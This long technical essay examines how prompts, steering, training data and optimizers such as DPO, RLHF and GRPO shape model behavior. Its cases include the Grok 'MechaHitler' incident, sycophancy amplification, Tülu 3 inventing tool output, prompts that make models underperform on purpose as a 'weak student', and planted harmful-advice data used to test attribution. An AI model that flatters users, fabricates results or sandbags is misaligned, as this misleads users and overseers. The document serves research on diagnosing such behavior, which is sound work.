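Steering also works better for some personas than for others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the target behavior.

| Kind of behavior | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
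| Misaligned behavior, such as sycophancy | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering shifts dispositions but cannot supply the facts a role needs. The model already has those facts, because a prompt brings them out. Steering also made answers less relevant and less coherent, which the trait scores do not reflect. Averaged over all trials, relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering and about 80 under prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Both scores come from a judge model, which may favor exaggerated portrayals, and the steering acted on a single layer. The paper names fine-tuning as a third method but gives no results for it, so it does not show how a trained-in character compares with a prompted or steered one.

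### Turning a prompt up

A persona prompt that changes nothing may be too weak for the model's training. Dong and colleagues found a way to strengthen a prompt without rewriting it. At each step a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Dong and colleagues run the model on the same conversation with the persona prompt and with a default one, then sample from

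softmax( z_persona + α · (z_persona − z_default) ).

Suppose "brilliant" is a third as likely as "risky" to be the next word under the default prompt, and equally likely under the persona prompt. The persona has tripled the odds of "brilliant" relative to "risky". Setting α = 1 triples them again, so "brilliant" becomes three times as likely as "risky", and with α = 2 it becomes nine times as likely.

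In one of the tests, models were told to play a strong or a weak student and were given school mathematics problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Strong, α = 0 | Weak, α = 0 | Weak, α = 1 | Weak, α = 2 | Strong, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92.5 | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.0 | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 83.0 |
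| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 89.0 | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 81.5 |

At ordinary strength, replacing the strong-student persona with the weak-student one lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for Qwen 2.5 14B and by 70 points for Olmo. Qwen can also act as a weak student, but the ordinary prompt is too weak to bring this out. At α = 1, its weak student gets 31.5% right while its strong student still gets 90%. Anyone who tested only Qwen at ordinary strength would therefore wrongly conclude that the persona does almost nothing.

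Stronger settings of α make the model worse in general. At α = 2 the strong student on Qwen 2.5 14B loses 17 points, so some of the weak student's errors at that setting come from lost ability rather than from playing the role. In another test, where the system prompt restricted the model to one subject, raising α reduced acceptance of on-topic questions in all five models. For Llama, acceptance fell from 98.9% to 43.9% at α = 2. Dong and colleagues report these figures but describe acceptance as stable.

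### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The first explanations concerned training. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that xAI spoke of updating the model. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reported that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected the posts came from an early release of the next model, Grok 4, and expected a fix to require retraining.

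Three days later xAI blamed instructions instead. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a code update had added an old set of instructions to Grok's input for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations (tests with parts of the text removed) and traced the behavior to three lines. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. The full statement, reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, adds that xAI deleted the instructions and replayed the threads that had triggered the behavior, and that no other service using its models was affected.

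Ablation is the right kind of test, and replaying the original threads is better than inventing new questions. But xAI published no rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the three lines explain all or most of the behavior, or whether any one of them would have been enough. The comparison with other services is weaker evidence, because those services also differ in their users and the text they receive.

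Outsiders could check little of this. xAI had published Grok's system prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after blaming an earlier scandal on an "unauthorized modification", according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the published history. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by July 6 xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. xAI did not blame that instruction, but the company also withdrew it after the posts, so a comparison of Grok before and after would have mixed the effects of both changes.

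The New York Times tested Grok's prompts from outside xAI by putting the company's dated public prompts into Grok through its API and asking 41 political questions. By July 11, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right and about a third to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). This is good evidence about the published prompts and political slant, but it does not bear on the unpublished lines or the threads of July 8. Once xAI had released those lines, others could have tested them in the same way, but they could not have confirmed that the weights were the same.

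A second Grok episode that month shows why prompt fixes need careful interpretation. When asked for its opinion on a contested topic, Grok 4 would search for Musk's. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the published prompt did not tell it to do this, but xAI's remedy, quoted in Willison (2025), was to change the prompt. As with GPT-4o, the prompt could suppress a behavior that it had apparently not caused.

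### What a prompt effect leaves open

xAI called the faulty update "independent of the underlying language model". That is true of the code, but the posts depended on the model too, since another model might have answered the same threads with a refusal. If xAI's ablations were sound, they showed that the instructions were necessary for the posts given those weights. Whether the instructions were sufficient for any model is a separate question, and answering it would take a run of the same text on different weights.

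In any test that changes only the prompt, the weights already permit whatever behavior the prompt brings out. If a persona raises flattery from 20% to 60%, the model could already flatter that much given those words. Training made the behavior available, but the test doesn't show how. The model may have learned it from pretraining text, example replies, preference tuning, or a character that its developers trained into it. The weak-student prompt barely changed Qwen's behavior but transformed Olmo's, which shows that the effects of training differ between these two models, which had different data and training methods.

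A prompt that has no effect is even weaker evidence about the weights. On Llama, the conscientious, agreeable persona looked almost perfectly safe, but steering produced unsafe replies from the same weights. Steering may reach states that no ordinary text would produce, so this does not prove that another prompt would have done the same. But it does mean that a developer who tries ten personas and sees no flattery cannot rule out that the trained weights would produce it under other conditions.

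## Tracing a behavior to the training data

Suppose the café assistant keeps flattering users after its developer deletes the persona prompt. The flattery then comes from the weights, and the developer wants to know which training examples caused it. The developer can work forward from the data by changing it, retraining, and measuring how often the new model flatters users, or work backward from a flattering reply by searching the data for the examples that led to it.

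Researchers can change training examples and measure the effect on a model's behavior, but they first have to guess which of perhaps a million examples to change. Data attribution helps them guess by starting from the behavior and searching for the examples that may have caused it. Recent tests suggest that these guesses are often less accurate than they seem.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the result of a forward experiment without running it. Imagine deleting one training example z, retraining, and checking how the loss L on some reply z′ (its negative log-probability) has changed. Nobody can afford to do this for every example, so an influence function approximates the answer from the finished model:

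I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes with a small change in each weight. The Hessian H describes the curvature of the average training loss. A high score predicts that deleting z would make z′ less likely.

The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely reach. H is also far too large to invert, so every practical version approximates it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked three approximations against retraining. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical construction, and kept the test items that only the full model got right. They then examined the ten training sentences with the highest influence on each item. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the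 construction. For "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best approximation scored 35%. Many of the misses were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee", but a developer who deleted the top ten would have left most of the direct evidence in place.

A high score can also come from incidental words. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that standard influence functions highlighted generic material, such as tax terms, because those words appeared in the test prompt. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting the examples.

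### Filtering and retraining

The direct way to check whether the examples a search flags cause a behavior is to delete them, retrain, and compare the result with a model retrained without the same number of random examples. Each check requires a training run, so Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, used an imitation of Olmo 3's SFT stage that took less compute. They trained a small set of added weights on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the data. Computing influence scores for just those examples took two hours on eight high-end GPUs.

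One study examined seven behaviors, including bold formatting, "both sides" framing, refusal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, it ranked the training examples using influence functions, activation comparisons, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations), and a language model as judge. Removing the top 10% generally reduced the behavior no more than removing a random 10%, with refusal the clear exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feeling" or "concern", yet the model still told users that their feelings were valid. Removing every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

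The training data may still have contributed to the behavior. Models trained only on coding problems also picked up the political lean and the both-sides framing. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits in an earlier training stage, and that almost any chat data brings it out. If many subsets of the data are each enough to produce the behavior, it will remain when any one of them is deleted. One caveat is that only 49% of the imitation's responses passed a check for usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published model.

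Replacing training examples can remove a behavior even when deleting them does not. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts, with replies either from Gemini 3.1 Pro or from Olmo's original data. Training on the Gemini replies gave the model a habit of doubting that the year was really 2026. For 734 prompts, one of the two replies mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini replies to those prompts with Olmo's removed the habit, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect, apparently because the remaining Gemini replies were enough to teach it.

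### Planted examples

A planted-example test checks whether a search method can find examples with a known effect that researchers have added to the training data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 ordinary chats with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Planted examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
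|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparing activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe did very well on the planted examples but failed on most of the natural behaviors. The planted examples made up half of this dataset, came from one source, and taught something that the other half did not. Passing the test therefore shows that a method can find a concentrated cause, but a natural behavior may not have one. The test also requires extra training runs and provides no direct evidence about the behavior that the developer wants to explain.

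### From an odd reply to a feature of the prompt

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across many examples instead of scoring them one at a time. Developers assemble SFT data from separate datasets, each meant to teach one thing. The paper argues that models also learn accidental differences between these chunks. The researchers studied Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Llama 3.1, because its roughly 940,000 SFT examples are public.

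Tülu 3 sometimes answers with computer code when a question merely uses formal words. The team's tool, TURF, traces such a reply in four steps:

1. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training reply. TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.
2. Given an odd reply, one judge model describes it without knowing what is wrong with it. A second judge picks the descriptions most responsible for the fault, here "The response provides extensive code examples".
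3. TURF retrieves the 1,000 descriptions of training replies that are closest in meaning to that one.
4. It counts the clusters of the prompts that produced those replies. The suspected trigger is the feature of the user's prompt with the highest count, here formal and elaborate vocabulary, with 831 hits out of 1,000.

TURF does not compare the hit count with how common the feature is in the rest of the data, so 831 hits would mean little if most prompts of every kind used formal vocabulary. A word count helps in this case, because "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

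There is better evidence that training data led Tülu 3 to use the Python library sympy on questions containing LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, against 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the replies use sympy. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it sometimes invents the library's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often and got fewer answers right. They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a dataset that asks for one-word answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2 7B, which had different training data, barely changed.

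A model can learn to respond to some triggers from very few examples. Tülu 3 learned from 220 prompts that Ai2 made it, and it sometimes also attributes other companies' models to Ai2. TURF found 212 of the 220 prompts.

### What retraining added

Adding LaTeX to a question shows that the notation changes the reply, but it doesn't show where the model learned to react that way. Murray and colleagues investigated two other behaviors by changing the training data and retraining the model.

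One habit Tülu 3 learned was denying true facts, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data include about 11,000 prompts from the CoCoNot dataset, which teach the model to push back on users. About 250 of them are false questions about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with responses that reject them. When the researchers retrained models with fewer of these rejections, or added correct answers to questions about real inventions, false denials became less common, and the models still rejected over 90% of the false questions. Leaving out CoCoNot also lowered the background rate of denials, so the invention questions were not the only cause.

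The other habit was ending solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". Over 100,000 training examples have this ending, and 93% of the replies to such problems end with the phrase. The researchers trained a grid of models on different amounts of this data, with the phrase left in or taken out. Models whose SFT data lacked the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. In the other models, its frequency depended on the data mixture.

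In Rosser and Lee's experiment, bold text persisted after much the same treatment. The results probably differed because earlier training had already made bold text part of how an assistant writes, while only the SFT data linked this odd phrase to two-part problems.

Tracing a habit to SFT data also doesn't establish how often the finished model will show it. Murray and colleagues followed three habits through Tülu 3's public checkpoints: very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, code without an introduction, and a particular solution format for elaborately framed mathematics problems. DPO and reinforcement learning generally did not remove the habits, but strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict. The retraining experiments did not include the full reinforcement learning pipeline, so they don't show how much the same repairs would help the released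 model.

### Preference data works through contrast

Someone inspecting a preference dataset will naturally read the chosen replies, since those are supposed to be the good ones. This can give exactly the wrong answer. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the model that minimizes the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected replies are independent draws:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · (π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x))^(1/β).

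DPO's effect on a behavior depends on how much more common the behavior is among the chosen replies than among the rejected ones. Suppose the café assistant praises half of all business plans, and its preference data contains praise in 20% of the chosen replies and 10% of the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen replies would pull the model down toward 20%. If replies differ only in whether they praise, DPO with β = 1 multiplies the odds of praise by (0.2/0.1)/(0.8/0.9) = 2.25, which raises the rate of praise from 50% to 69%. With β = 0.1, the optimum is praise nearly every time.

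In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with the number of bold section headings in a reply from Llama 3.2 3B, which is easy to count.

| Training | Headings in chosen reply | Headings in rejected reply | Headings the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

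The model turned nearly every word into a heading, although a reader of the chosen replies would have predicted fewer headings. The equal and reversed pairs show that the difference in headings between chosen and rejected replies caused this, since DPO changed almost nothing when both replies had the same number of headings.

A model can even pick up a trait that no reader would notice from the difference between chosen and rejected replies. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) scored ordinary preference pairs by how much a system prompt describing a trait increased a model's preference for the chosen reply over the rejected one. DPO training on the top-scoring pairs increased the trait more than training on random pairs. The trained models included four that were unrelated to the scoring model.

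Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen replies matters most. On a chat benchmark, improving the chosen replies while keeping the quality gap between chosen and rejected replies about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap without changing the chosen replies added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained it on replies from a 3B model paired with worse replies from a 1.5B model, and the resulting model matched the official Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks. In their analysis, the gap mattered most once the chosen replies passed a low quality threshold.

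The disagreement comes partly from what each team varied. Pan and colleagues narrowed the gap between the two replies but always kept the better one in the chosen position, so they never tested equal or reversed pairs. Both teams also measured general quality, which doesn't show which side of the pairs has more flattery, as someone tracing that behavior needs to know. The chosen replies are a better guide in one setting, when the model being trained writes the rejected replies itself. Pan and colleagues show that DPO then comes close to SFT on the chosen replies.

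### Comparing and repairing preference datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of whole datasets. They ran DPO with the same settings on each of five public datasets, using a Llama and a Qwen model already trained on Tülu 3's SFT data. The Tülu 3 preference data gave both models their best average score. The coding dataset had a less consistent effect. It raised Llama's coding score from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its science score from 55.0 to 45.1. It raised Qwen's coding score by a similar amount without changing its science score.

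These datasets differ in their prompts, replies, labels and size, so comparing them shows which is better but not why. To examine the individual pairs, Djuhera and colleagues scored each one with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, its scores matched the label for only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the other pairs may be near ties, but a sizable minority may train the model toward the worse reply. A mixture that the team filtered using such scores was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and performed better.

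Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) searches backward from a behavior to the training data, using both replies in each preference pair. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had refused after SFT, when they came with a formatting instruction. For each of 378,000 preference pairs, the researchers subtracted the rejected reply's activations from the chosen reply's, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the change in the model's behavior. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, and retraining with their labels swapped reduced them by 78%. Once the team had built the probe, the ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a judge model.

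Filtering succeeded here, but the behavior was refusal, the only one that Rosser and Lee could also filter. The SFT checkpoint refused these requests, so DPO had introduced the problem and the DPO data were the right place to search.

### Separating example replies from preferences

To find out whether example replies or preference pairs had more effect, a developer has to add them separately. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven scholars in three teams spent about a year turning a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law into about 2,800 example replies and 5,400 preference pairs. The researchers trained three versions of a 4B Gemma 3 model through SFT and DPO: a baseline without the new data, one with the new examples, and one with both the examples and the pairs. The three team leaders compared the versions' answers to 150 new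 questions without knowing which version had written each answer.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline against examples | 14.4% | 51.3% |
| Baseline against examples and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% |
| Examples against examples and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% |

The effect of the examples is striking because they made up only about 0.1% of the SFT data. Rosser and Lee removed a hundred times that share and usually saw no special effect. But the two experiments are very different, since the examples added material that the rest of the data lacked, while Rosser and Lee removed material that the remaining data duplicated.

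However, longer answers may account for some of the gain. The model with the new examples averaged 340 words per answer, against 152 for the baseline, and longer answers won more often. Some extra length was intended, because answers under the framework should give context and explain scholarly disagreement, but the study can't separate the effect of length from that of content. The judges also showed little agreement on individual questions, although each favored the new data overall.

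The further gain from the preference pairs was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The experts had written the chosen reply in 91% of the pairs, so SFT had probably taught much of the same content already. The result therefore doesn't show that preference data matter less than examples. Training a fourth model on the pairs without the examples would have shown what the pairs could do alone.

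### Which claims need retraining

A correlation is enough to show what a dataset contains and to rank the possible sources of a behavior. It can also justify a fix that takes little work. For instance, some Tülu 3 examples respond with a short story to a simple question about getting a child to enjoy reading, and a developer can delete them without first proving what effect they had on the model. The case for a causal link is fairly strong when the behavior is too specific to have many possible sources, as when Tülu 3 credits Ai2 with other companies' models. The case is weak for flattery or bold text, which a model could have learned almost anywhere in its training data.

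Retraining is necessary to support a claim that a behavior would disappear without certain examples, that one dataset contributed more than another, or that the data were not responsible. The comparison should include retraining with randomly chosen examples removed, and it should use several seeds. The report should state whether the examples were deleted, rewritten or swapped.

Tools that predict the effects of training may reduce the number of training runs needed. Goodfire, which sells such a tool, reports in *Predictive Data Debugging* that it predicted which behaviors DPO would strengthen or weaken with an R² of 0.9, meaning the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation. The analysis depended on open data, and Ai2 notes that it had published both replies in every preference pair. *Where do LLM values come from*, which used simpler methods to try to predict changes in values from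 post-training data, calls its results "somewhat inconclusive". Even when a prediction is accurate, the fix still has to be tested. Goodfire's tool found the preference pairs associated with invented web links, but the company's interventions only partly reduced how many links the retrained model made up.

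## Testing the optimizer with the data held fixed

A developer who has traced an assistant's flattery to its preference data may still not know whether another training method would have produced less of it from the same data. To test this, the developer can train copies of one checkpoint on that data with different methods and compare how often they flatter. The results are harder to interpret because two methods rarely move a model equally far from its starting point, and a method that samples new replies during training does not train on the same text as one that doesn't. Some theory helps to predict what each method should do and to recognize a real difference between them.

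### What optimization amplifies

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how optimizing a fixed reward r changes the rate of any behavior. As before, the ideal RLHF solution multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Write k = 1/β for the optimization strength, and let g be 1 for replies that show the behavior and 0 for the others. Then

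(rate after RLHF) − (rate before) = Cov(g, exp(k · r)) / Z,

where the covariance and Z, the average of exp(k · r), both run over the starting model's replies. RLHF therefore amplifies any behavior that is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies, whether or not the labelers cared about it. If flattering replies happen to be better organized, and labelers like organization, flattery goes up too.

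For a yes-or-no behavior with starting rate p, the right-hand side equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(k · r) among replies with and without the behavior. If the model always or never shows the behavior at the start, p(1 − p) is zero. The replies then don't differ in the behavior, so weighting them by reward can't change its rate.

Rejection sampling follows a similar rule. Its selection step, best-of-N, keeps the highest-scoring of N replies. If no two replies tie, this changes the rate by N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than the given one. Raising N, like raising k, puts more weight on the top of the reward distribution.

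Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, they used system prompts to produce 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. A different model then answered with best-of-N. As N grew, it agreed more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The score gaps may partly reflect tone, because the two sets of replies came from different system prompts, but they predicted the direction of the change.

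In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive how much a trait's average level changes in a single training update. The change equals the covariance between the trait and ω, the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a hint about the answer. The reward depended only on correctness. Across runs, they varied how often the training hints were right, from 10% to 90%. The accumulated covariances closely followed the measured change in how far a wrong hint swayed the model.

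That agreement is expected, because the researchers calculate ω from the already updated model. For a fixed trait, the equation therefore has to hold, apart from sampling error. It describes each update after the fact and does not predict the next one. The design still illustrates well why an optimizer has no fixed effect on sycophancy. The optimizer and the reward stay the same across these runs, but following the user's hint is associated with high reward only where the hints are usually right.

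### When a difference in strength looks like a difference in method

Suppose a starting model agrees with the user in 30% of its replies, and the reward depends only on agreement. Best-of-4 returns a disagreeing reply only when all four samples disagree, which happens with probability 0.7⁴ = 24%, so agreement rises to 76%. RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(k × gap), where the gap is the difference in reward between agreeing and disagreeing. When k × gap is 2.0, the odds rise from 0.43 to 3.17, which is also an agreement rate of 76%. Neither method changes the relative odds among the agreeing replies or among the disagreeing ones, so the two policies are identical up to rounding.

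| Best-of-N | Agreement | RLHF strength × gap that gives the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| N = 2 | 51% | 0.9 |
| N = 4 | 76% | 2.0 |
| N = 8 | 94% | 3.6 |
| N = 16 | 99.7% | 6.6 |

In this example, best-of-16 and RLHF at 6.6 both give 99.7% agreement, while best-of-4 gives 76%. A team that compared only best-of-4 with RLHF at 6.6 would be changing the method and the strength together. It might report that RLHF makes models more sycophantic, even though the difference in strength explains the whole gap.

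Some differences between methods are not differences in strength. Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, while RLHF also uses their size. We can illustrate this by putting numbers on a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, 5% of the disagreeing replies score 5 because they are superb corrections, and the rest score 0. At k = 0.25, RLHF raises agreement from 30% to 33%. At k = 1, it lowers agreement to 12%, because the exponential gives the superb corrections much more weight. Best-of-4 raises agreement to 67%, because four samples usually contain no superb correction and any agreeing reply then wins. No value of k takes RLHF above about 33%, so changing k cannot make it match best-of-4. Two RLHF runs on the same reward can also move agreement in opposite directions if they use different values of k.

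Some papers define β in opposite ways, so anyone comparing optimization strengths across papers has to check the definition. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the penalty, so a small β means strong optimization, while Shapira and colleagues use it for the strength itself. With a reward gap of one point, β = 0.1 as a penalty gives the ratio of 22,000 from the first café example, but as a strength it gives only 1.1.

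### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

DPO's loss has its minimum at the RLHF optimum under demanding conditions. Labelers' choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the labeled pairs must cover the possible replies and be numerous enough to estimate how often each reply wins. The model must also be able to represent the optimum, and training must reach it. If all these conditions hold, choosing DPO over RLHF with the same β changes the compute needed for training but not the resulting behavior.

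Real models and datasets break these conditions in different ways. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that RLHF can beat DPO when the reward model can express the true preferences but the assistant cannot represent the ideal policy. A reward model that is too limited puts RLHF at a disadvantage, because the assistant is then trained on the wrong reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyzes DPO when the model cannot fit all the preferences. The result is then a compromise that weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so duplicating some pairs can change the outcome even if the labelers' preferences stay the same.

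With a finite set of labels, reply A may beat reply B every time the pair appears. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the model raises A's probability relative to B's, so the result also depends on when training stops. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which DPO's implied rewards drifted toward infinity and even the preferred replies ended up with almost no probability.

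Yang and colleagues argue that the RLHF and DPO objectives are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum ranks the preferred reply above the rejected one. Suppose the starting model finds the candid café reply B 20 times as likely as the flattering reply A, while labelers favor A by one reward point. With β = 1, RLHF multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.7, which leaves B about seven times as likely as A. DPO's minimum gives the same ratio if labelers pick A 73% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a one-point gap. Yang and colleagues point out that DPO can reduce its loss while the model still favors B, and they treat this as a departure from RLHF, but the RLHF optimum also favors B. Their argument for a difference depends on treating the winner of each pair as certain, which is again the problem of finite labels.

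In theory, then, DPO and RLHF can match exactly or differ a good deal, and the size of the difference between PPO and DPO may depend on the dataset. Measuring how much the method matters in a particular case requires training runs.

### GRPO against rejection sampling on the same prompts

GRPO scores each reply against a group of others for the same prompt, so a group whose replies are all right or all wrong has no effect on the weights. GRPO therefore filters the prompts, and the model learns mainly from problems it sometimes solves. This filtering may be GRPO's whole advantage. If so, a simpler method should do as well on prompts filtered in advance.

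Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested this idea with a factorial design. Each problem gives a range of whole numbers, applies several filters and transformations, and asks for one result, such as a count or a median, that a program can check. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with two methods on three sets of prompts, using three seeds for each of the six combinations:

- The easy set has 100 problems that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts.
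- The mixed set has 100 problems, about a third each easy, medium and hard.
- The curated set has the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model solved at least once but not every time.

For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry drew 192 replies per problem from the base model, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. GRPO ran for 300 steps and sampled fresh replies from the current model at each step. Both methods used the same checker and the same limit on reply length. The table gives the percentage of 300 new problems each model solved when it always picked the most likely next token. The base model solved 67.3%.

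| Training prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

On the curated prompts, GRPO led by 12.0, 10.3 and 10.3 points in the three pairs of seeds. Its lead was similar on every set of prompts, so there is little sign of an interaction between method and prompts. Rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted before training that curation would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Curation made no detectable difference to GRPO, as one would expect if GRPO already does the filtering.

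Poor tuning of rejection sampling is unlikely to explain GRPO's lead. Chaudhry tried 27 configurations of rejection sampling, nine for each set of prompts, but only one GRPO recipe, which was based on earlier work. The number of sampled replies is also unlikely to explain the lead. On the curated prompts, GRPO used 19,200 replies and rejection sampling used 14,016, but on the easy and mixed prompts both used 19,200, and GRPO's lead was almost as large. Chaudhry added the comparisons on easy and mixed prompts after seeing the test results, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than the planned one.

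Part of the gap comes from which model generates the replies. Chaudhry ran rejection sampling in three rounds, drawing each new round of replies from the model trained in the previous round. Accuracy on the curated prompts rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. This gain is uncertain because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The three-round version also trained for more steps and on more correct replies.

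The other 7.7 points could come from several sources, which the experiment does not separate. GRPO learns from failed replies as well as successful ones and compares replies within a group. It also refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three and used a higher learning rate on these prompts. Fresh samples could explain more of the difference than a test with only three rounds could show, since Sheng and colleagues nearly matched reinforcement learning on logic puzzles by running SFT on replies that an improving model had written.

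The rejection sampling setup may also have been weaker than necessary. It kept every correct reply, and the base model gets most of its correct replies on easy problems. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 replies it trained on came from hard problems, where most of GRPO's improvement appeared. Limiting the number of replies per problem might have narrowed the gap. Chaudhry therefore claims only that GRPO beat this recipe at this budget.

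### Checking what the reward and the length limit contributed

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without making it better at solving problems, for instance by making its answers easier for the checker to parse. To test for this, Chaudhry ran GRPO on the mixed prompts with two altered rewards, using one seed for each. A random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%, and a reward for stating an explicit final answer, right or wrong, gave 63.7%. The correctness reward gave 78.7% with the same seed, so on this measure GRPO's improvement depended on rewarding correct answers.

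The results differ when the models sample their replies at random instead of always taking the most likely token. The base model then solved 42.5% of the problems, the single-round rejection-sampling models solved 51–54%, and the model rewarded only for format solved 60.3%. Better formatting alone could therefore explain the entire apparent gain from rejection sampling on this measure.

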